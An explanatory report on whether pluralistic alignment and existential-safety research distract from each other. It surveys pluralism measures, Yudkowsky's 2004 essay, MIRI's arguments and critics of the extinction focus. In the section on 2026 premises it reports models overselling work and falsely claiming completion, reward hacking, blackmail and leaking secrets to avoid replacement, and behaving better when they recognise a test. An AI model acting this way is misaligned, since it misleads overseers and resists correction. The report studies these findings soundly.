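# Arguments that pluralistic alignment and existential-safety research distract from each other

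## The two kinds of research, and what a crowding-out claim says

Pluralistic alignment research aims to make AI systems reflect diverse human values and viewpoints instead of one set or an average. Existential-safety research aims to prevent AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. Some people concerned with extinction argue that work on values and viewpoints takes effort away from preventing catastrophe. Some critics argue the reverse, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from who controls the values of the AI systems people already use. Both complaints are often called "distraction", a word that covers several claims, some about what work is worth and others about cause and effect.

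### Pluralistic alignment

After a language model's initial training, developers usually have people rate its answers and then reward the model for answers that score well. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the model toward an averaged preference and treats disagreement among the raters as noise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual result as alignment to a "Silicon Valley default". In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argued that the disagreement is information worth keeping, and they had some evidence that standard training loses it. They measured the distance between the distributions of models' and people's answers to the same survey questions, where zero means the two are identical. For Google's Gemma model and Japanese respondents, the distance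 was 0.33 before alignment training and 0.51 after it. It also grew for nearly all the other models they tested.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how much the forms differ by applying each to the same question, whether the city should expand car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model might reply, "Some people want car-free streets across the city, some want them with exemptions, and some want to keep the present access.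 Here is the case for each." The hard part is deciding which answers to include, because a poor choice produces false balance, in which a fringe view is presented as equal to a well-supported one.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can adopt a chosen perspective and answer faithfully from it. A model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility might reply, "Expand car-free streets only where drop-off points keep every address within reach." Somebody still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a perspective meant to represent a whole group can become a stereotype.

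Distributional pluralism means matching a population's distribution of answers. If half the residents favour broad expansion, 30% favour expansion with exemptions and 20% prefer no change, then a model asked the question a hundred times should answer "expand broadly" about fifty times, and any single answer may be one-sided. In symbols, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x and P_H is the frequency of that answer among people in group g. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll but unsuitable for customer support. A model that does this also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people in the group hold them.

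The g in that formula matters because a model can match a whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one favouring an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups matches the combined population perfectly, at 50%, but is wrong by 0.6 about each group. Anyone who claims that a model is pluralistic therefore has to say which people the claim is about. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani collected, up to October 2026, only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and an actual human population to check it against.

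Viewpoint balance, the even treatment of competing political or moral positions in a model's answers, is one part of pluralistic alignment. It differs from distributional pluralism, which would not give two positions equal space if 80% of people held one of them. Anthropic tested six models for viewpoint balance in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave them 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposite political sides on the same topic, and had one of its own Claude models grade whether the replies were equally thorough and helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

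A high score on such a test is little evidence of who controls an AI's values. Anthropic wrote the list of ideal behaviours for Claude, chose to concentrate on current US politics, and regularly revises Claude's standing instructions. Any company could keep all of that power to itself and still score 97%. A public vote could also instruct a model to favour one side, which would spread control widely but make the answers lopsided. The wider question is who gets to choose the alignment target, meaning the person, group, rule or set of values that an AI system should follow. Sorensen and colleagues deliberately leave that question open, though their methods could help a model follow many people's values once someone has decided whose values to include.

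### Existential safety

This report uses Andrew Critch's definition of existential safety. In 2020 Critch, an AI researcher then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, distinguished the term from two others that online forums on AI risk treated as near-synonyms. He used "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, with existential safety as an extreme special case. He used "AI alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what a person or institution wants.

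*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes an interview in which Critch recalled that people worried about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it, at a time when it was hard to talk about bad outcomes. This confusion led some of them to insist that keeping self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety.

His distinction between alignment and existential safety is more substantial. Technical alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue an intended goal, whoever chose it. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "aimability" and calls the choice of goals "goalcraft". Critch doubts that aimability is enough. He compares the problem to pollution, where every car goes where its driver wants but the air gets worse for everyone. Many AI systems,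 each doing what its user wants, could likewise together cause a disaster that no user intended. He therefore rates some research on collective choice highly as a contribution to existential safety.

Critch's definition includes outcomes that are morally as bad as extinction, and people can disagree about which outcomes those are. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that the philosopher Toby Ord counts unrecoverable dystopias as existential catastrophes, but they consider only extinction because most of the debate about AI does. If a world ran permanently on one company's values with everybody alive, it would not be an existential catastrophe if only extinction counts, but it might be under the broader definition. In that case, some work on who controls AI's values is existential-safety work and cannot be a distraction from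 it.

### What "distraction" can mean

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise the usual complaint that focusing on improbable existential catastrophes diverts finite talent, funding and attention from harms that are already happening. Two claims in this complaint need separate support, that the focus diverts resources and that those resources would do more good if spent on present harms.

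The claim about doing more good is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money, time or attention. Suppose a donor gives a million dollars to a project on national opinion in chatbots, and a critic thinks the money would have achieved more against extinction. The critic may be right even if no extinction researcher lost any funding, because the donor might never have considered funding one. The disagreement depends on how likely catastrophe is, how much a million dollars can do about it, and what the opinion project is worth, so budget figures cannot settle it.

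Displacement means that more of one kind of work causes less of the other, so establishing it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues examined each effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction, checking whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for instance, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion while warnings of extinction multiplied. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then prompted the warnings.

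Timing can also create a false appearance of crowding out. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied donations around major charity appeals, a case far from AI but with good data. The appeals raised giving to the charity that ran them, with no offsetting fall later. Gifts to other charities also rose at first, but a compensating drop followed because donors had given earlier than they otherwise would have. Anyone who looked only at the later months would have seen donations to other charities fall and wrongly concluded that the appeals had displaced them.

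Dilution is a loss of focus or support when one term comes to cover very different problems, and it can happen without any researcher changing jobs. Albergotti (2024) reported this worry in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, when "safety" had come to cover problems ranging from human extinction to the ethnic mix in AI-generated pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for many years, wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. Others in the industry feared that "safety" would become a partisan word and lose support. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the field had always been broad and that other people were trying to narrow it.

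Neither side can claim the word "safety" on historical grounds. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Relative to that definition, systemic injustice and existential risk are both later additions. Usage is still shifting. The forum post *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety* quotes a researcher who says, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". It is plausible, then, that the labels confuse people, but neither Albergotti's interviews nor Fearnley and Habli's history measures whether any funder or legislator withdrew support because of the confusion.

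### A test for displacement

Suppose someone adds one unit of work, say one researcher's year, to field A, where the unit is worth a. A share d of that unit, the displacement rate, comes out of field B, where a unit is worth b. The world gains a and loses d × b, so the addition does net harm only when a is less than d × b.

The values in the table are made up to show how the calculation works. The first three rows are for someone who thinks a year of existential-safety work is worth 10 and a year of pluralistic alignment work is worth 2. The last two rows swap those values.

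| Work added | a | b | d | Net change (a − d × b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic alignment | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | +1 |
| Pluralistic alignment | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Existential safety | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | +9 |
| Existential safety, values swapped | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | +1 |
| Existential safety, values swapped | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | −3 |

For someone who thinks existential-safety research is five times as valuable as pluralistic alignment research, the break-even rate is 0.2. They should still welcome an extra year of pluralistic alignment research if less than a fifth of that year is taken from existential-safety research.

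Since d cannot exceed 1, the addition can do net harm only if a is smaller than b. The two displacement complaints therefore cannot both be right on one scale of values, though they can be if each camp uses its own. The camps may then agree about every fact and still accuse each other, which helps to explain why they keep repeating the same argument. An opportunity-cost claim is much weaker because it requires only that a be less than b. It holds in four of the five rows, including two where the extra work does good on balance.

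The test has limits. The value of one more unit depends on neglectedness, or how little work a problem receives relative to its importance, so a and b shift as fields grow. If work on A brings new people into B, then d is negative and B gains as well. Swoboda and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that attention to existential risk has raised attention to other AI risks. The formula also does not cover dilution, which lowers the value of work already under way. If a hundred units worth 10 each lose 1% of their value to a muddled label, the total loss is 10, the same as losing one whole unit.

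Most of the disagreement about facts is about d, which depends on who is choosing. For one researcher deciding between a project on pluralism and a project on extinction, d is 1, because each year spent on the first is a year not spent on the second. The test is then whether a is less than b. For the field, d can be lower. If the researcher leaves a post in existential safety and the laboratory hires an equally good replacement, existential safety loses little.

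Where the two fields have separate funders, d may be close to 0. Sorensen and colleagues thank the US defence research agency DARPA, the Office of Naval Research, the Institute for Humane Studies and the Allen Institute for AI for supporting their roadmap. None of these exists to fund work on extinction, and it is very unlikely that the money would otherwise have gone there. But this is one paper, and fields with separate funders may still draw on the same researchers. The paper's twelve authors could have spent their time on something else.

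### What the published evidence compares

Hardly any published evidence measures d between pluralistic alignment and existential safety. Most of it compares extinction risk with "current harms" or "AI ethics", which only partly overlap with pluralistic alignment. Bias against a group is closely related to a model's failure to represent that group's opinions. But pluralistic alignment does not address other current harms, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and invasions of privacy, and a model that can argue faithfully from a Kantian or a Confucian standpoint may not reduce any current harm.

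In the best-known experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction lowered concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Their respondents were members of the public, who don't allocate research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly says that the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

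Counts of research papers have a similar gap. To measure how much the safety and ethics communities collaborate, Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers into the two fields, using a keyword list for each and then a language model as a filter. Neither list contains "pluralism" or "pluralistic alignment". "Human feedback" is a safety keyword, "participatory AI" is an ethics keyword, and the filter's instructions put value alignment under safety. A paper on training a model with ratings from a more diverse public could therefore be counted as safety, ethics or both.

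## The case that debating AI's values takes effort from preventing catastrophe

The complaint that arguments over values delay work on preventing catastrophe is more than twenty years old. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and warned readers against spending their time arguing about it. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay.

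### The 2004 essay

Yudkowsky divided the problem of building a safe superintelligence into three tasks. The easiest was keeping the system's goal stable while it rewrote its own code, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing something good for the system to do was harder. The hardest was designing a goal framework that would not automatically wipe out humanity. For example, a developer might train an AI to make people smile and get a machine that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

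He called arguing about the choice of goal "easy, fun, and distracting", since the designer's intentions have no effect on the outcome until somebody solves the technical problem. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote a superintelligence, he answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, an outcome no different from the smiley faces. He worried more about well-meaning academic and corporate researchers, because they were far more likely to build one first.

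He thought people argue about goals anyway because they focus on whatever is easiest to argue about, and because political argument feels like progress to human minds, which evolved in tribes of about two hundred people. He offered no measurements for either claim.

The essay is nevertheless mostly about the choice of goal. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. The programmers would have no more say than anyone else. He hoped this would give people nothing to fight over while the AI was being built.

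The dispute over values arose again within the proposal. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after this reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. One correspondent was alarmed and wanted some rights that no vote could remove. Yudkowsky refused to write them in because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everybody, and he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong.

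He required anyone on the SL4 mailing list who wanted to argue about what the extrapolated volition would decide, or what world it would create, to donate to the Singularity Institute first. The price was $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity, the expected arrival of superintelligence. Past donations counted. People could still point out problems or discuss the technical work for free, so the policy was much narrower than a ban on discussing values. The donations also compensated the technical project for volunteer time that speculation might take from it.

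Yudkowsky conceded that a project could fail as easily at the last step, choosing what the AI should do, as at the start. Failures at the last step are rarer only because a project has to get through all the earlier ones first. He wrote that most revolutions that succeed then fail at being nice. Developers who solved the technical problem but chose carelessly might build machines that protect human life without regard for liberty. A much later forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes a related failure. It predicts that the first AIs with human-level general abilities will probably take orders from the people running the project, and that vicious people could order theirs to attack first.

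The warning and the concession are compatible. Suppose p is the chance that developers can make a superintelligence pursue the goal they intend, and q is the chance that they then choose a good goal. The chance of a good outcome is p × q, so raising p by one percentage point adds q points, while raising q by one adds p points. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, raising p by a point helps five times as much as raising q by a point. If p is 0.9 and q is still 0.5, raising q helps more. These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out how much work each point takes. If a year of research could raise q by five times as much as it could raise p, both kinds of research would help equally in the first case. The difficulty of the technical problem therefore doesn't by itself show that an extra researcher should work on it.

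### The premises in 2026

The argument has four premises: catastrophe is likely by default, nobody can yet install chosen values in a superintelligence, the effort available for prevention is scarce, and debates about values attract more attention than they merit. The first two depend on the state of the technology, while the fourth is mainly about people. Scarcity also depends on the technology, to the extent that AI systems can do the research themselves.

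MIRI still holds that catastrophe is the default. In *The Problem* (2025), its research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the same case that year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's central claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

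Other people who take the danger seriously give lower numbers. MIRI itself quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who once said that 10% over twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and another time that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and judged its thesis unproven. The lower the risk, the weaker the case for putting technical work ahead of choosing values. Someone who accepts 10% has good reason to work on preventing extinction but much less reason to call work on values a distraction.

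The premise about installing values has changed since 2004. In the smiley-face example, the developers ask for the wrong thing and get it. MIRI now puts more weight on inner alignment (getting any particular goal into a system at all) than on outer alignment (picking the right goal). MIRI thinks developers are so far from being able to "make wishes" that a badly chosen wish is not the main danger.

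Yudkowsky and Soares explain why in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, one of the answers on their book's website. Suppose a company trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the company can't tell from the painted barn which one the AI cares about. The difference might appear only when the AI became much more intelligent or gained control of its surroundings.

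They apply the same reasoning to arguments about a chatbot's politics. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that training a young AI to speak in corporate platitudes has "little bearing on what it will pursue" as a superintelligence. Their example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. Musk said that he had tried to get the behavior he wanted by changing the instructions, but that the problem lay in the underlying model.

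This is a serious challenge to anyone who offers pluralistic alignment as protection against catastrophe. Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism all describe a model's answers, and a model may answer questions about human values well without acting on those values. Yudkowsky and Soares give a current example in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* Asked in the abstract, chatbots readily say that feeding a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, yet some have done so hours into a conversation. The example shows a gap between knowledge and behaviour, but not its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model might have trouble using what it knows in a long conversation.

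Even if their argument holds, developers' intentions still matter for the AI systems people use now. Models' scores varied widely in Anthropic's test of viewpoint balance, and the companies' training choices probably explain much of the variation. Those choices matter to someone worried about how chatbots treat political questions this year, whatever a superintelligence would do.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that control over current models is still far from reliable. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. He noted that many employees of AI companies disagree and consider the models well aligned. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise reports that researchers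 have not fully solved problems such as dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. These failures to do what the user asked are weaker evidence for the book's further claim that training leaves an AI with strange goals it would pursue at humanity's expense.

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites more alarming experiments, in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The researchers designed artificial situations to provoke this behaviour, so the results show what models can do under pressure but are little evidence of how often they do it in ordinary use. The paper also cites a study which found that models can recognise a test and behave better during it. If so, a good score on any behavioural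 test, including a test of pluralism, is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

Developers improve their models by finding failures and fixing them, and MIRI accepts that this method works for present systems. It expects the method to break down with superintelligence because the first serious failure could leave no chance to fix it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so that prediction is untested. The premise that developers cannot yet install values in AI therefore looks right for superintelligence but only partly right for current models.

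Research effort was more obviously scarce in 2004, when Yudkowsky knew of no proposal but his own that planned for the programmers' moral mistakes. The field has since grown, and AI systems may be able to take over some of the research. Windows on Theory rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough for AIs to "take it from here". Yudkowsky and Soares object that people could not tell whether an AI's solution was correct, mistaken or a trap. If they are right, more AI labour would not help much, because expert judgement would still be scarce.

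The claim that values receive too much attention has the weakest support. Yudkowsky's account of tribal psychology may explain why people enjoy arguing about values, but it does not show how much research those arguments replace. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the character of AI models is among the most important and most neglected factors in how the arrival of superintelligence goes. Yudkowsky and MacAskill could both be right, since a topic can fill social media while very few people study it carefully.

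In an essay on human and AI values, Carlsmith imagines people who share Yudkowsky's outlook hearing the question "aligned with whom?" as "monkey politics", a fight over a poisoned banana. He concedes that the question can divide people who need to cooperate, that it can encourage a race to build AI first, and that it won't matter if everyone is dead.

But Carlsmith also argues that the theory used to dismiss the question "aligned with whom?" gives a reason to ask it. Yudkowsky has argued that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values could make the future almost worthless. One of his examples is a future in which people live in machines that give them pleasant experiences without any contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with that future. If small differences in values are so dangerous, differences between people may be dangerous too, unless people would come to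 agree after reflection. Carlsmith does not treat the two dangers as equal, because he thinks many human-led futures would be far better than one run by an AI with alien goals.

### Politics before superintelligence

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected early on that Yudkowsky had dismissed too much as politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) read Yudkowsky's essay as recommending that political disputes over AI design be ignored, because good and evil designers were equally likely to produce a dangerous system. He thought this left only one plan, for the Singularity Institute to build superintelligence before anyone else. He gave the institute little chance against Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

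Even if the institute won, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, Davida faced the threat of prison if he continued or publicised his work. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to shut itself down if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, but a shutdown would not stop another group from building a superintelligence without that safeguard.

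Hibbard's objection is strongest where the 2004 essay confuses the question of what a superintelligence should want with the political questions of who may build one and whether anyone should. The first question may be pointless while nobody can make a superintelligence want anything, but the political questions matter before the technical problem is solved, and matter more if it never is. Hibbard was also pessimistic about the politics, because he expected voters to gain so much from AI development that they would oppose any attempt to stop it.

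MIRI has since moved toward this kind of politics. It now wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend backing off from it for the foreseeable future. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they say they do care whose values shape the future, and that locking civilisation into the values of 21st-century humans would be dystopian. They think a halt is the best way to keep people alive and leave time to choose well.

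In 2004, a debate over values might have taken effort from technical research, whereas by 2025 it might have taken effort largely from a campaign for political agreement on a halt. Arguing over whether an AI should have American or Chinese values could hinder that campaign by making each side more eager to build first. Discussing how countries could share control might help the campaign by making a halt easier to accept. Under the 2004 warning, both debates are distractions, but only the first clearly works against a halt.

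In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) accepts that superintelligence could threaten human survival, but he thinks the basic danger is the power it would give people, even if it stayed under control. He argues that much alignment research, though well meant, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. If so, moving a researcher from debating AI's values to alignment research could increase the risk.

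### The 2024 dispute over "AI safety"

The argument about dilution does not depend on MIRI being right about superintelligence. It became pressing in early 2024, after Google's Gemini model generated pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Albergotti reported that people in the field feared such incidents would hurt the whole AI safety movement. That week, a White House advisory committee discussed what the term "AI safety" should cover. One attendee worried that grouping content moderation with the prevention of bioweapons would lead conservatives to take "AI safety" to mean "woke AI".

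Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long focused on existential risks, wanted people to name the particular problem they meant, so that someone worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. Yudkowsky went further and guessed that researchers on AI bias were trying to broaden every term for preventing extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He based this on his experience that most of them were scornful of extinction risk. Their scorn is poor evidence of such a plan, and people may simply use "safety" broadly because they think unfair or abusive systems are unsafe.

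Albergotti agreed that the problems needed separate names, although he saw present AI as automation, not the beginning of a superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. The comparison is a fair warning against overloading one agency, but a less persuasive argument against using one word for several problems, since a government can fund separate teams under one heading.

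Alondra Nelson, the former White House official, argued that AI safety had always been a broad field because it began among academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams. In her account, Britain's AI Safety Institute came later and narrowed the subject to technical problems in future systems. She said American policy also covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. According to Albergotti, however, a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term "AI safety" for most of the previous decade, while people studying bias and surveillance thought they worked in other fields.

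Nelson's better answer to the fear of dilution was that her examples had some support from both parties. A broad definition does not have to reduce political support if the added problems are popular. But her examples did not include the ethnic mix in generated pictures, the issue that had caused the alarm, so her reply does not settle whether that issue did damage.

In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares later mentioned the Gemini pictures of "racially inclusive Nazis" alongside MechaHitler as things developers produced by accident. On that reading, the controversy over representation was also evidence about how well a company could control its model, and studying it could contribute to work on preventing catastrophe.

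Separate names would probably reduce the confusion, and no one would have to stop studying values to adopt them. But by 2024 "AI safety" was attracting large public and private investment, and researchers who gave up the label might lose access to some of it.

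## The case that a focus on extinction neglects who controls AI's values

By 2023 governments and companies were putting large sums into "AI safety", and some researchers who study AI's effects on society thought this spending reflected too narrow an idea of danger. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House official Alondra Nelson made this case that July in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They observed that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning a summit. Lazar and Nelson judged the technical agenda that was shaping research priorities to be inadequate.

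In its reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the research institute Data & Society said that the technical agenda could not settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern a technology that might transform society. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, the institute wrote that unchecked digital technologies "are used to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights". It proposed a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the institutions and power relations in which people build and use it.

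*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives an example of what a purely technical approach can miss. A thoroughly reliable surveillance system may still be dangerous if an authoritarian government uses it to suppress dissidents. More testing would not remove the danger, because the system already does what its owner wants.

The example supports the claim that technical work is not enough. The cuts to trust-and-safety teams are weaker evidence that their funding went to safety research, because technology companies laid off many kinds of staff in 2022 and 2023. A company could have cut those teams without hiring any alignment researchers.

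Critics have since made three claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the focus on extinction takes money and staff from other work. Another is that it treats "human values" as settled, which leaves developers to choose them. Some critics also say that it gives developers authority as guardians against a danger they themselves describe. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true if the others were false.

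### Money and staff

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made the claim about resources in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence gets far too much money and attention. They cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, according to a 2023 tally, along with OpenAI's grants for aligning superhuman AI and a British-led international fund for alignment research.

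They also inspected job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025. Many seemed to be for work on speculative scenarios, and fewer were for research on societal impacts. This is weak evidence, because advertisements show which posts were vacant that day but reveal little about how many people a company employs or what it spends. Their example of a societal-impacts job was a manager of environmental and supply-chain responsibility, which has no obvious connection to whose values a chatbot follows. They also don't compare the $336 million with a total for work on accountability, or show that such work shrank as the alignment money grew.

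Loi and colleagues have a better argument about how funders compare causes. Longtermism, as they define it, holds that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and 10¹⁵ people could live in the future if humanity survives. The project then saves a billion lives in expectation, more than almost any project for people alive today could save. These numbers are invented, but Loi and colleagues object that real estimates are hardly better, because probabilities of an unprecedented event are personal judgements. They add that a right is not a quantity that a large enough benefit elsewhere can cancel. In their view, longtermists and people working on present harms cannot have a real dialogue, because one framework "is designed to override the other".

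That conclusion follows for a funder with a fixed budget who ranks everything by this sum. Many people worry about extinction for reasons that don't depend on the sum. Someone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's figure of a 10% chance of extinction over twenty years should expect, on average, roughly 800 million deaths among people already alive, which is a reason to worry even without longtermism. The sum also ranks outcomes rather than fields of research. Loi and colleagues describe a route to collapse in which human-rights violations weaken democracy, countries stop cooperating, and nobody can deal with existential threats. If that route is as plausible as they think, longtermists should favour working on it by their own arithmetic. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists underrate such long causal chains, but grant that confirming this would take empirical research.

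James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in his 2025 *Noema* essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that every moment spent debating the alignment of an AI that does not exist is a moment not spent on harms affecting millions today. This assumes that all the time spent on future AI would otherwise go to present harms, which is probably not true of a whole field. His example from American policy is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but placed its most forceful duties on the developers of very large models. The order shows where the government put its emphasis, but not that it would have done more about discrimination if nobody had worried about future models.

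### Who chooses the "human values"

The claim that developers choose whose values AI follows does not depend on budgets. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) starts from the usual description of alignment, in which AI should follow "the values of humanity". The set of values that everyone shares can shrink but never grow as more people are included. LaCroix thinks that for all of humanity this set is effectively empty, unless it contains ideas such as fairness and welfare that are too abstract to guide a machine. Anyone who builds a working system therefore has to decide whose values count.

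LaCroix analyses the decision with the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may not do what the principal wants. Here the agent is the AI system. Its formal objective may be a poor proxy for the real goal, its principals may be unable to check what it does, or it may have several principals who want different things. He treats these as separate axes of misalignment because fixing one does not guarantee progress on the others.

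Predictive policing, LaCroix's main example, fails in all three ways. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but the software learns from records of past arrests, which partly measure where the police have patrolled. Heavily policed neighbourhoods therefore look dangerous, receive more patrols and produce more arrests. The residents cannot inspect the model and have the least power to correct it. LaCroix calls the people who make, sell, regulate or use a system its "shareholders" and the people it affects its "stakeholders". The groups can overlap, but he expects the most serious misalignment where they don't. A system could be transparent and do exactly what its shareholders want while working against everyone else, so he thinks we should ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed.

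LaCroix expects this to get harder as AI systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts them with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow goal and few people with competing interests in the result. His prediction is a claim about the structure of the problem, and he has not measured it.

There is good evidence that developers currently choose AI's values. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which says that the model reflects "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by extension OpenAI's. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that such methods impose a narrow group's preferences on a very wide public and centralise control over knowledge in already influential institutions.

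It is harder to show that the focus on extinction causes this neglect. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% did not define values and 91% did not say which group's values an AI should follow. They agreed with one another 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and 80% of the time on whether it named a group. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.22 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the general pattern is believable.

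The sample consists of papers found by following citations from four well-known works, mostly about training ordinary chatbots with human feedback. Only some of the papers linked alignment to superintelligence or catastrophe. Because the percentages cover the whole sample, they cannot show whether researchers worried about extinction are more likely than their colleagues to neglect the question of whose values AI should follow.

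One paper in the sample fits the complaint closely. Burns and colleagues (2023), as Smart and colleagues quote them, wrote "No need to solve human values". They assumed that researchers could align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe before answering hard philosophical questions about values and how to combine them. This is a claim about what to do first, and it does not treat values as settled. But until those questions are answered, the company training the model decides its values by default. Smart and colleagues fear that today's practices will "ossify". If they do, postponing the questions amounts to deciding them in the developers' favour. If later institutions can easily revise a model's values, the harm is limited to the years in between.

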